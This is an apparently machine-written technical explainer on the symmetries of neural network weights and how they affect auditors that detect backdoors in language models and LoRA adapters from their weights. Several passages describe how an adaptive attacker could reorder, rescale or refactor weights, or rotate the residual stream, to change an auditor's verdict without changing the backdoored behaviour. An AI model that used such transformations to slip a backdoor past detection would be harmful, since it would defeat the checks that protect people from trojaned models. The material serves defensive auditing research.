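# Weight symmetries and the auditing of neural networks from their weights

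## What a weight-space auditor does, and why one model has many weight files

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and a weight file stores them as named matrices and vectors. Anyone who has the file and knows the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers, can run the model.

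A weight-space auditor is a classifier that takes a model's weight file and returns a judgement about the model without running it. The best-studied judgement is whether the model has a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, often a rare word or phrase. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoored language model as a function with two branches, one for the attacker's output when the trigger is present and one for ordinary output when it is absent. Most auditors are themselves trained models. A developer collects many weight files, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, and trains a classifier on the labelled files.

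Many of the files that need vetting are not whole models. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular job, once meant saving a complete new copy. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves only a correction. For a matrix W₀ in a fixed, publicly known base model, a LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, the factors B and A, and the adapted layer computes

y = W₀x + BAx.

The update is the product ΔW = BA. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the rank, r) of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 128 times fewer. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, found a median rank of 16 among some 7,000 public LoRA adapters. The median adapter file for a base model with 8 billion parameters took up about 160 MiB, while a full copy of the model would need many gigabytes.

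### Why read the weights at all

Files this small are easy to share. Most of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, which reported more than 2 million public models on its site (Hugging Face, 2026). *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRAs there in the hundreds of thousands. On 24 November 2026 Kliukovkin counted 8,530 adapter repositories for seven base models. To test one adapter by its behaviour, someone has to load the base model, attach the adapter and generate answers to a set of prompts, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

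A bigger problem than cost is that a behavioural test is certain to reveal a backdoor only if some test prompt contains the trigger, which the defender does not know. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports this limitation in its own behavioural detector, which depends on its probes happening to overlap the trigger's neighbourhood. The weights encode the backdoor whatever the prompt, which is the argument for static analysis in Bulut's *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026). Static analysis also avoids running an untrusted model.

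The argument is sound within its limits, but Bulut's own results show that it is too strong to claim that only the weights can reveal a backdoor. A large language model flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when it read a one-page summary of the weight change, but it flagged 41 when it read a comparison of outputs from the base and adapted models on six example tasks. The reviewing team in this set-up does not know the trigger, so the backdoors must have left traces in ordinary outputs too. The language model had no training on labelled backdoors, and classifiers with such training do much better on adapters.

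*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. It found that weight analysis was fast and needed little compute. The method worked best on smaller models for which the defender had reference examples, and less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which needs more compute and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Weight analysis therefore seems most useful as a first pass over a whole hub, with slower tests reserved for files that look suspicious.

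### One function, many files

The auditor's input is a list of numbers. The property it must judge usually belongs to the function those numbers compute, that is, to the map from inputs to outputs. Sun and colleagues' two branches mention only what goes in and what comes out. A great many different files compute the same function, and a tiny network is enough to see why. Take one input x and two hidden neurons:

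f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x + 1) − 5·ReLU(x − 2).

Each neuron has an incoming weight, a bias (the constant it adds) and an outgoing weight, so the file holds (3, 1, 2) followed by (1, −2, −5). Swapping the two neurons changes the number in every position of the file but leaves the sum the same. The sum also stays the same if the first neuron's incoming weight and bias are doubled and its outgoing weight is halved, which turns (3, 1, 2) into (6, 2, 1). ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles, so 1·ReLU(6x + 2) equals 2·ReLU(3x + 1) for every x.

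A layer of 16 neurons has about 2 × 10¹³ equivalent orderings, and a small image classifier with three such layers has about 9 × 10³⁹, not counting rescaling. LoRA adapters can also be changed without changing ΔW, for example by doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A. More generally, (B, A) can be replaced with (BG, G⁻¹A) for any invertible r-by-r matrix G.

A *function-preserving change* is any change to the weights that leaves the model's output the same for every input. A *symmetry* is a family of such changes that one can compose and undo, such as all the reorderings of a layer's neurons. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) formally define a symmetry as a group acting on the weights. Some function-preserving changes don't belong to a symmetry because they can't be undone. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero,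 setting its incoming weights to zero doesn't affect the output, but it erases their old values.

The *orbit* of a weight file is the set of all weight settings reachable from it by a given symmetry. The two-neuron network has an orbit of two files under reordering and an infinite orbit under rescaling. Because an orbit depends on which symmetries have been listed, two files can compute the same function but lie in different orbits if the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues note that the full set of symmetries is often hard to characterise, so researchers work with known parts of it.

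A quantity is *invariant* if it is the same for every member of an orbit. The sum of all the biases in a layer is invariant to reordering but not to rescaling. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that if a function-preserving change alters a quantity, that quantity describes the particular weight file and not the function the file computes. Real detectors use both invariant and non-invariant quantities. For example, the features in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* include the overall size of the product BA, which stays the same when B is doubled and A is halved. They also include the logarithm of the ratio between the size of B and the size of A, and the same change multiplies that ratio by four.

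A computation is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. For example, one stage of an auditor might use the same formula to compute a score for each neuron. Swapping two neurons in the file then swaps their scores, so the stage is equivariant. The sum of the scores stays the same, so it is invariant. Auditors often need the equivariant stage because a quantity that is invariant from the start may discard too much information.

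A developer can get a similar effect in two ways without designing the classifier around the symmetry. The first is to compute a *canonical form*, one standard representative of each orbit, before the auditor reads the file. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scales each neuron so that its incoming weights and bias together have length 1, adjusts the outgoing weight to compensate, and then sorts the neurons. In the example above, (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 1) both become roughly (0.95, 0.32, 6.32). The second is *augmentation*, in which the developer trains the auditor on randomly transformed copies of each weight file, all with the same label, and hopes that it learns to ignore the differences.

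Some questions an auditor might answer are about a model's history rather than its function, such as which optimiser trained it. Two files that compute the same function can have different histories. An auditor built to identify the optimiser would lose evidence if it ignored the scale of the weights.

### Accidental and deliberate variation

Arbitrary coordinates make auditing harder even when nobody is trying to fool the auditor. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that a randomised training run is equally likely to arrive at any ordering of the hidden units. The weight in row 3, column 7 of one model therefore has no particular relation to the weight in the same position of the next, and a classifier that compares weights position by position fits noise. When they trained detectors on models that had started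 from random weights, a detector given the unsorted weights could struggle to beat guessing, and sorting the values within each matrix helped a great deal.

However, sorting slightly hurt when all the models were fine-tuned from the same base. The base model had already fixed the order of the neurons, so positions corresponded across models, and sorting destroyed that useful information. Adapters share a base model by construction, so their updates ΔW have much less accidental reordering, although the factors B and A can still change without changing ΔW.

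A shortcut is harder to notice than noise, because it raises the auditor's accuracy on the developer's own test set, while noise lowers it. Cha and colleagues trained small networks that each draw one of six kinds of shape, and then trained readers to name the shape from the weights. A simple linear reader using weight statistics was right on 96.7% of the test networks. After the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons in a way that left every network's drawing unchanged, it was right on 24.2%, not far above the roughly 17% expected from blind guessing. Of its 120 verdicts, 87 changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. When the neurons' scales were normalised first, the same kind of reader reached 97.5% on both the original and the transformed files. The weights had therefore contained information about the shape, but the first reader had relied on patterns left by the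 training procedure instead. These are toy networks, far simpler than a language model, but the ordinary accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

Reese and colleagues observe that an attacker can easily permute a network's neurons, and they give this as the reason one of their teams built detectors that ignore neuron order. Permuting the neurons leaves the backdoor and the model's ordinary answers unchanged, so a behavioural test would show no difference beyond tiny rounding effects. If an auditor's verdict depends on neuron order or weight scale, an attacker can change the verdict without changing how the model behaves.

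The two situations also call for different standards of proof. Accidental variation follows the distribution that training produces, so an auditor that errs on a small share of that distribution may be good enough. An adversary can choose any member of the orbit and needs only one that the auditor passes as clean, even if a random transformation would rarely produce it. Published detectors mostly address the easier situation. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who does not adapt to its detector, and Bulut did not test one who does.

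### From predicting accuracy to screening adapters

The field grew more out of curiosity about training than out of security. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers and showed that 56 simple statistics of a network's weights could predict its accuracy, explaining more than 98% of the variation. They knew that reordering filters leaves accuracy unchanged but did not build this symmetry into their predictors, suggesting it as a next step. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a line of encoders from 2023 onwards that account for neuron reordering by design. Backdoor detection developed in parallel, with the TrojAI programme announced in 2019 and under way from 2020. *PEFTGuard* then addressed adapters, with a public benchmark of 13,300 of them, and several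 adapter detectors followed in 2026. Most recently, language models have been used to read weights directly. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes work in which GPT-6 Astra read small networks from their raw numbers, and another project that fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose backdoors in small transformers.

### The order of work

For someone building or vetting an auditor, the problem breaks into steps that depend on one another.

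1. List the symmetries of the models under audit. They follow from the architecture. ReLU allows any positive rescaling of a neuron, for example, while the smooth function tanh allows only a flip of sign.
2. Decide which of them the auditor should ignore, given the property it has to judge.
3. Build that in, through the classifier's architecture, a canonical form or augmentation.
4. Test the result on pairs of original and transformed files. The disagreement rate, the share of models on which the verdict changes, needs to stand next to accuracy, because an auditor that calls every file clean never disagrees with itself. The tester should also run both versions of each model, since rounding can spoil a change that is exact on paper.
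5. Ask what remains open to an adaptive adversary, someone who knows how the auditor works and prepares the weights to pass it. Such a person can look for function-preserving changes that nobody listed, or can retrain the model so that the function itself shifts a little and the backdoor survives. Retraining may cost the attacker something in reliability or quality, and how much it costs is a matter for experiment.

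## Listing the symmetries of a full network, from simple layers to transformers

Most symmetries of a network follow one pattern. Two sets of weights sit on either side of some operation, and a change to the first set passes through the operation and cancels against a change to the second. Take a layer with incoming weights W₁, outgoing weights W₂ and a nonlinear function σ:

y = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

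Suppose an invertible matrix g satisfies σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z) for every z, where ρ(g) is another invertible matrix. Zhao and colleagues show that replacing W₁ with gW₁, b₁ with gb₁ and W₂ with W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ then leaves y the same for every x. Listing the symmetries of a layer therefore means finding the matrices g for which such a ρ(g) exists.

### Ordinary layers

For every common nonlinearity σ, reordering a layer's values before applying σ gives the same result as reordering them afterward. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so Pz contains the same numbers as z in another order. Because σ acts on each number separately and in the same way, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, which is about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for n = 32.

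Trained networks differ in the order of their neurons mainly because they start from different random weights. Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, found that changing the order of the training batches made no noticeable difference to neuron order, and neither did using a completely separate training set from the same distribution.

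Rescaling works for fewer functions. For ReLU, the doubling and halving shown earlier works with any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Take

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x + 1) − ReLU(x − 2).

At x = 3 this gives 2·10 − 1 = 19. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4:

f(x) = ½·ReLU(12x + 4) − ReLU(x − 2).

At x = 3 this gives ½·40 − 1 = 19 again, and the two formulas agree at every other x too. But the largest weight has gone from 3 to 12, so an auditor that used the largest weight as a feature would get a value four times as high for the same function. The factor has to be positive, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). Each neuron has its own factor, so a layer of n neurons has n continuous degrees of freedom.

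Rescaling by 4 causes no rounding, short of overflow or underflow, because computers store weights in binary floating point, where multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses this to make weight files smaller. In its small example, two matrices together contain six different values, from ¼ to 8. Rescaling by 2 and 4 leaves only the values 1 and 2, without changing the product of the matrices at all. The entropy of the stored values, a natural statistic for an auditor to compute, falls from 2.5 bits to 1 bit.

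The function tanh has no scaling rule, but it does satisfy tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Negating a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together therefore preserves the network's output. A layer of 32 tanh neurons has 2³² such sign patterns, about 4.3 billion, in addition to its orderings. Sine allows the same sign flips, and because sin(z + 2π) = sin(z), adding 2π to a neuron's bias also preserves the output. Adding π works too if the outgoing weights change sign, because sin(z + π) = −sin(z). The bias of a sine neuron therefore has infinitely many equivalent values at regular intervals. In practice these shifts are only approximate, because floating point cannot represent π exactly.

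GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many older language models use, allows only reordering of neurons. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that rescaling a GELU neuron changes the function the network computes.

At the other extreme, every invertible matrix passes through if there is no nonlinearity at all. For any G in GL(n), the set of invertible n-by-n matrices,

W₂W₁x = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x.

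That gives n² continuous dimensions. LoRA adapters contain pairs of matrices like this, and so does every attention head in a transformer.

### Attention heads

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a vector of d numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it back. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

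Attention runs in several parallel heads. Each head computes a query W_Q x_m for the token at position m, and a key W_K x_n and a value W_V x_n for the token at position n. All three have length d_h, often 128. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, and softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a matrix W_O maps the average back to the residual stream.

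Written out, the score is

x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_n.

The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product, so replacing W_Q with GW_Q and W_K with G⁻ᵀW_K (the transposed inverse) preserves every score for any invertible G. Similarly, replacing W_V with SW_V and W_O with W_OS⁻¹ preserves the head's output for any invertible S. This works despite the averaging between W_V and W_O, because the averaging mixes tokens while S mixes coordinates. With d_h = 128, G and S each contribute 128² = 16,384 dimensions of symmetry per head. The layer adds its heads' outputs together, so reordering the heads also preserves the layer's output.

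Published lists don't always agree on these entries. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) allows every invertible matrix between values and outputs, but only orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) between queries and keys. Substituting G into the score formula shows that every invertible matrix works there too. Allowing only orthogonal matrices would give 8,128 dimensions for the queries and keys of a 128-dimensional head, about half the true number.

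*Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) works out the smaller freedoms that biases add. The query and key biases must change along with their matrices. In a basic transformer, however, the key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and such a shift does not change softmax's output. The attention weights add up to 1, so the value bias contributes a constant that the output bias could supply instead.

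### How rotary encoding and grouped queries shrink the list

Nothing in the score so far depends on where the tokens stand in the text. Early transformers added a position vector to the input, which leaves the symmetries of attention as they were. Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which pairs up the coordinates of each query and key and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. The score becomes

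x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ R(n−m) W_K x_n,

where R(n−m) is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens.

The same change as before now produces GᵀR(n−m)G⁻ᵀ in the middle. This equals R(n−m) only if Gᵀ commutes with the rotation, and it has to do so for every distance. Since the pairs rotate at different speeds, G cannot mix one pair with another. Within a pair, it can only rotate and stretch, which means it has the form

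[a −b; b a], with a and b not both zero.

That leaves two free numbers per pair, or d_h per head. For a 128-dimensional head, the query–key freedom drops from 16,384 dimensions to 128. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under conditions discussed below, the only other query–key freedom is the order of the heads. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) reports half as many dimensions because it counts the rotations but not the stretches.

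RoPE doesn't rotate values, so it preserves the freedom between values and outputs. But it removes the freedom in the key bias, which now contributes a different amount to the attention score at each distance.

Grouped-query attention also shrinks the list. To save memory, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. A change G to the shared key matrix requires the matching change to every query head in the group, so the heads cannot change independently. Morrow gives the numbers for Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads in 8 groups. Without RoPE, grouping would cut the query–key freedom per layer from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072. With RoPE as well, 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions remain.

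The value–output freedom in the same layer is still 8 × 128² = 131,072 dimensions. This is more than 99% of the attention layer's continuous freedom, so a developer who designs an auditor to handle only queries and keys would miss nearly all of it.

Grouping also restricts how the heads can be reordered. Query heads can trade places within their group, and whole groups can trade places. For 8 groups of 8 heads, this allows about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ orderings, compared with 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ for 64 independent heads.

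### The feed-forward block

Older transformers use an ordinary two-layer block here, often with GELU, and it contributes only reorderings. Llama-style models use a SwiGLU block:

y = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each intermediate channel has a row in W_gate, a row in W_up and a column in W_down. Reordering the channels in the same way in all three matrices preserves the output. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that the same holds for other gated blocks, whatever function they apply to the gate. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 channels in each block, which can be ordered in 11,008! ways, a number with nearly 40,000 digits.

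The up path has no nonlinearity of its own, so multiplying a channel's row of W_up by c and dividing its column of W_down by c leaves the network's output exactly unchanged. The formula in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that c can be any nonzero number, including a negative one. If the up path has a bias, the channel's bias entry must also be multiplied by c.

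The gate cannot be rescaled. Doubling a gate row changes the function, because SiLU(2) is about 1.76 while 2·SiLU(1) is about 1.46. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a SwiGLU block still has as many scaling dimensions as a ReLU block of the same width, one per channel. These scalings involve a different pair of matrices, so a developer who copied the ReLU rule and rescaled the first matrix in the file could easily pick the gate and break the model.

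Bento and Seabra explain that nothing more general works because a rotation mixes channels, while SiLU and entry-by-entry multiplication treat each channel separately. The rotation therefore cannot pass through them.

Reading gradients instead of weights wouldn't avoid the problem. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this rescaling multiplies one matrix's gradient by c and divides the other's by c.

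### The residual stream, and two accounts of RMSNorm

The changes to a transformer described so far each stay within one layer, but a change to the coordinates of the residual stream affects the whole model. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and replace every stream vector h with Qh. Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW, including the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ. Since WQᵀQh = Wh, the layers still compute what they did before.

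The normalisation step before each read complicates this symmetry. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, divides h by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The problem comes from the gains rather than the division, since Q preserves length, and the literature gives two seemingly incompatible answers about their effect.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, treat rotation of the residual stream as a symmetry. The set of d × d orthogonal matrices has d(d − 1)/2 dimensions, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that models with RMSNorm generally allow only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip the sign of each. There are 2ᵈ·d! signed permutations,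 a finite set with no continuous dimensions.

Both answers are correct, and they differ in whether the gains must stay separate. Suppose that there are two coordinates with gains 1 and 2. To preserve the function after a rotation by 45 degrees, the diagonal matrix of gains would have to become

[1.5 −0.5; −0.5 1.5].

RMSNorm stores only one gain per coordinate, so it cannot represent the off-diagonal −0.5. Signed permutations cause no problem, because swapping coordinates only swaps their gains and flipping a coordinate's sign doesn't change its gain.

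However, we can fold the gains into the next matrix by multiplying each of its columns by the corresponding gain and then setting every gain to 1. This preserves the function, and any orthogonal Q then works, as Sweeney also notes. Even without folding, two coordinates can rotate into each other if they have equal gains at every normalisation in the model. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models and found none, although up to 345 coordinates had tied gains within a single layer.

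Folding also preserves the network's function. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) mentions a general version, in which the gains are multiplied by any non-zero factors and the matrices that follow are divided by the same factors. Ordinary fine-tuned models have their gains in the usual place, so signed permutations describe their symmetries well. But someone preparing a file deliberately can fold the gains away, rotate the residual stream, and then split off new gains that look normal. The list of symmetries for files from unknown sources therefore has to include full rotations.

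LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2 and BERT, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Flipping only some of the signs changes that average, so Sweeney's list for LayerNorm contains only reorderings and the flip of all signs at once. Without the gains, LayerNorm also has a continuous family of symmetries, which *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes as the rotations that keep the all-ones vector fixed.

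Sweeney checked these rules by applying random permitted changes to seven models. The raw output scores changed by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips, which aren't permitted in GPT-2 because it uses LayerNorm, changed its scores by 105.8.

Sweeney also tested the effect of ignoring signs. He changed the order and signs of the coordinates in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, then converted a sentiment-classification adapter to match. When the conversion accounted for both order and signs, the adapter's accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 originally. When it accounted only for order, accuracy fell to 0.523, no better than the model without an adapter. Lists that include only permutations of the residual stream, such as Wolanowsky and colleagues', are therefore incomplete for Llama-style models.

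Two entries in the list, both at the ends of the model, count as symmetries only under some definitions of its output. Wolanowsky and colleagues include reordering the vocabulary, which permutes the embedding matrix and the final unembedding matrix together. This preserves the function only up to a renaming of the tokens, so it isn't a symmetry for a model with a fixed tokenizer, the program that converts text to token numbers. The other entry is adding the same vector to every token's row of the unembedding matrix. This shifts all the raw scores by the same amount, so the probabilities after softmax stay the same. It isn't a symmetry if the model uses the same matrix for embedding, because the input embeddings would then change too.

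### Quantities that stay the same

Each symmetry on the list leaves some quantity unchanged, and an auditor could read that quantity instead of the raw weights. For a ReLU neuron, one candidate is the outgoing weight times the incoming weight and bias. In the worked example, 2·(3, 1) and ½·(12, 4) both equal (6, 2). But neurons that compute different functions can share the same product. A neuron with incoming weight −3, bias −1 and outgoing weight −2 also gives (6, 2), but it contributes 0 at x = 0, where the original contributes 2. The auditor would also need the sign of the incoming weight.

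For an attention head, the invariant objects are the query–key product W_QᵀW_K and the value–output product W_OW_V. In a model with RoPE, the query–key product still stays the same under every invertible G, but most choices of G now change the function, so two heads that behave differently could look identical to an auditor who compares only these products. The products W_QᵀR(n)W_K for all distances n, which Tran and colleagues use in their proof, fully describe the head's scores. They can all be built from two fixed matrices per coordinate pair, one multiplied by the cosine of the rotation angle and the other by the sine.

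For a SwiGLU channel, the fixed quantities are the gate row and the product of the down column with the up row. The order of heads and channels is still arbitrary, so the auditor must treat these quantities as unordered.

Rotating the residual stream by Q changes the query–key product M into QMQᵀ but leaves its singular values unchanged. These non-negative numbers measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of its principal directions. Singular values alone don't describe how one layer connects to another, but the product of a reading matrix and an earlier writing matrix does. With the gains folded in, the rotation leaves this product unchanged too, because (W_read Qᵀ)(Q W_write) equals W_read W_write.

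### Where the list is provably complete

A list of symmetries is complete if any two weight files that compute the same function are related by symmetries on the list. Zhao and colleagues review proofs from the early 1990s that, for tanh networks, neuron reorderings and sign flips form a complete list under known conditions. With one hidden layer, the main condition is that no neuron is redundant.

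ReLU networks are harder. Consider two networks with four hidden neurons each:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(5 − x) + ReLU(x + 4) − ReLU(−x − 4)

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, both networks compute 2x − 1 for every x. No reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, because their neurons switch on at different points. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) calls equivalences that reordering and scaling don't explain "hidden symmetries". For networks with one hidden layer, a 2020 result in Zhao and colleagues' survey rules them out unless two neurons share a switching boundary, as they do here. For deeper networks, the proofs cover only certain layer widths. They guarantee that a set of weights has no hidden symmetries, but that set may be far from all weights. In experiments, hidden symmetries were rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper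 ones.

The results for a single attention layer are stronger. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, without RoPE, the layer's only symmetries come from the two invertible matrices per head and the order of the heads. The proof assumes that every query, key, value and output matrix has full rank and that no two heads have the same query–key product. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* also proves that there are no hidden symmetries for generic weights (all weights outside a negligible set). Tran and colleagues' theorem for RoPE has similar conditions, but replaces the single query–key product with the products for all distances.

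These conditions hold for practically all trained weights, but they can fail. For example, two heads with the same query–key product attend to tokens in the same way, so only the sum of their value–output products matters, and weight can shift from one head to the other. If a head's output matrix is zero, its query and key matrices can take any values. Someone who chooses the weights deliberately can create such cases, so an auditor facing an adversary cannot assume that weights are generic.

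Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, find the same groups for attention with and without RoPE. They count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters, about 1% of the total. This matches 12 layers of 12 heads with d_h = 64, since 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648. In GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the changes on their list preserved the output to machine precision, while changes that violated the symmetry conditions caused large errors. Such tests confirm that the listed changes are symmetries, but only the proof can show that the list is complete.

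Wang and Wang describe the symmetries of a full model as a product of separate groups, one for each layer. This product leaves out rotations and relabellings of the residual stream, which change all the layers at once, so the result doesn't cover every symmetry of a whole model, despite the paper's title. It is best read as complete for attention layers when the coordinates of the stream are fixed.

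No proof gives a complete list of symmetries for a whole transformer. Tran and colleagues know of no complete characterisation across the layers of a deep model, and Wolanowsky and colleagues say that their own list for full language models is not maximal. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) comes closest, describing all the symmetries of generic deep attention networks, but only for a simplified attention without softmax. The following list is therefore a minimum set of tests for an auditor. An auditor whose verdict changes under any of these symmetries is flawed, but one that passes every test may still be sensitive to a symmetry nobody has listed.

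| Component | Symmetry | Size | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of n neurons | Reorder neurons | n! orderings | Same nonlinearity for every neuron |
| ReLU neuron | Incoming weights and bias × c, outgoing ÷ c | 1 dimension per neuron | c > 0 |
| Tanh or sine neuron | Flip all signs | 2 choices per neuron | None |
| Sine neuron | Add a multiple of π to the bias | Infinitely many separate values | Odd multiples also flip the outgoing signs |
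| Query–key pair, no RoPE | GW_Q, G⁻ᵀW_K | d_h² dimensions per head | G invertible; one G per group if heads share keys |
| Query–key pair, RoPE | Rotate and stretch each coordinate pair | d_h dimensions per head | Pairs rotate at different speeds; one change per group if heads share keys |
| Value–output pair | SW_V, W_OS⁻¹ | d_h² dimensions per head | S invertible; one S per group if heads share values |
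| H attention heads | Reorder heads | H! orderings | With grouped queries, only within groups and between whole groups |
| SwiGLU block with d_ff channels | Reorder channels | d_ff! orderings | Gate, up and down matrices move together |
| SwiGLU channel | Up row × c, down column ÷ c | 1 dimension per channel | c ≠ 0; gate stays the same |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains folded in | Any rotation or reflection | d(d − 1)/2 dimensions | Same change throughout the model |
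| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains separate | Reorder coordinates and flip signs | 2ᵈ·d! choices | No two coordinates have equal gains at every normalisation |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains separate | Reorder coordinates; flip all signs together | 2·d! choices | Same change throughout the model |
| Normalisation gains | Gains × non-zero factors, next matrices ÷ the same factors | d dimensions per normalisation | Every matrix that reads the result changes |
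| Unembedding matrix | Add one vector to every token's row | d dimensions | Output means probabilities; separate embedding matrix |

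## Listing the symmetries of a low-rank update

Replacing a LoRA adapter's factors (B, A) with (BG, G⁻¹A), for any invertible r × r matrix G, leaves the update ΔW = BA unchanged because G and G⁻¹ cancel in the product. Reordering the r inner components, flipping their signs and rescaling them are all special cases. G has r² free entries, so the symmetry has r² continuous dimensions per adapted matrix, or 256 at rank 16. A rank-16 adapter that covers seven matrices in each of 32 layers has 57,344 such dimensions in total.

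Take

B = [1 0; 0 2], A = [3 0; 0 1], G = [1 1; 0 1].

The new factors are

BG = [1 1; 0 2], G⁻¹A = [3 −1; 0 1].

Both pairs multiply to [3 0; 0 2], so the singular values of the product stay at 3 and 2. The squared norm (the sum of the squared entries) rises from 5 to 6 for the first factor and from 10 to 11 for the second. Replacing G with 100G changes the squared norms to 60,000 and 0.0011.

For a single update, this list is complete if both factors have full rank, meaning that none of the r inner components is redundant. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024) proves that any two such pairs with the same product differ by some G. Suppose B′A′ = BA. Multiplying on the right by A′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹ gives B′ = BG, where G = AA′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹. Substituting this back gives BGA′ = BA, and because the columns of B are independent, GA′ = A. Since A has rank r, G must be invertible, so A′ = G⁻¹A.

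An auditor that reads ΔW therefore keeps all the information the factors contain about the model's function and discards their arbitrary coordinates. It doesn't have to write out the full matrix. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) computes the singular values and directions of ΔW directly from the factors.

Adapters with equal updates are guaranteed to behave the same only when each is used on its own. Some tools combine two adapters by averaging their B matrices, averaging their A matrices and multiplying the results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, show that the outcome depends on how each adapter is factored. If both adapters have b = a = 1, the merged update is 1 × 1 = 1. If the second adapter instead has b = 2 and a = ½, its own update is still 1, but the merged update is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. An audit based on an adapter's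 ΔW therefore does not cover the results of such merges.

### Why neuron order matters much less

Many of a full network's symmetries are neuron reorderings. Adapters mostly lack these symmetries because the base model is fixed. Row 7 of ΔW is added to row 7 of W₀, so it always affects the same neuron. Swapping rows 7 and 8 of ΔW without changing W₀ would give each neuron the other's update and usually change the function the network computes.

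An experiment by Putterman and colleagues supports this. They trained 3,900 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion and used the weights to predict how well each adapted model's images matched their prompts. A plain neural network given the flattened factors had a test error of 0.988, no better than guessing. The same kind of network given the flattened products had an error of 0.169, although its design did not account for neuron order.

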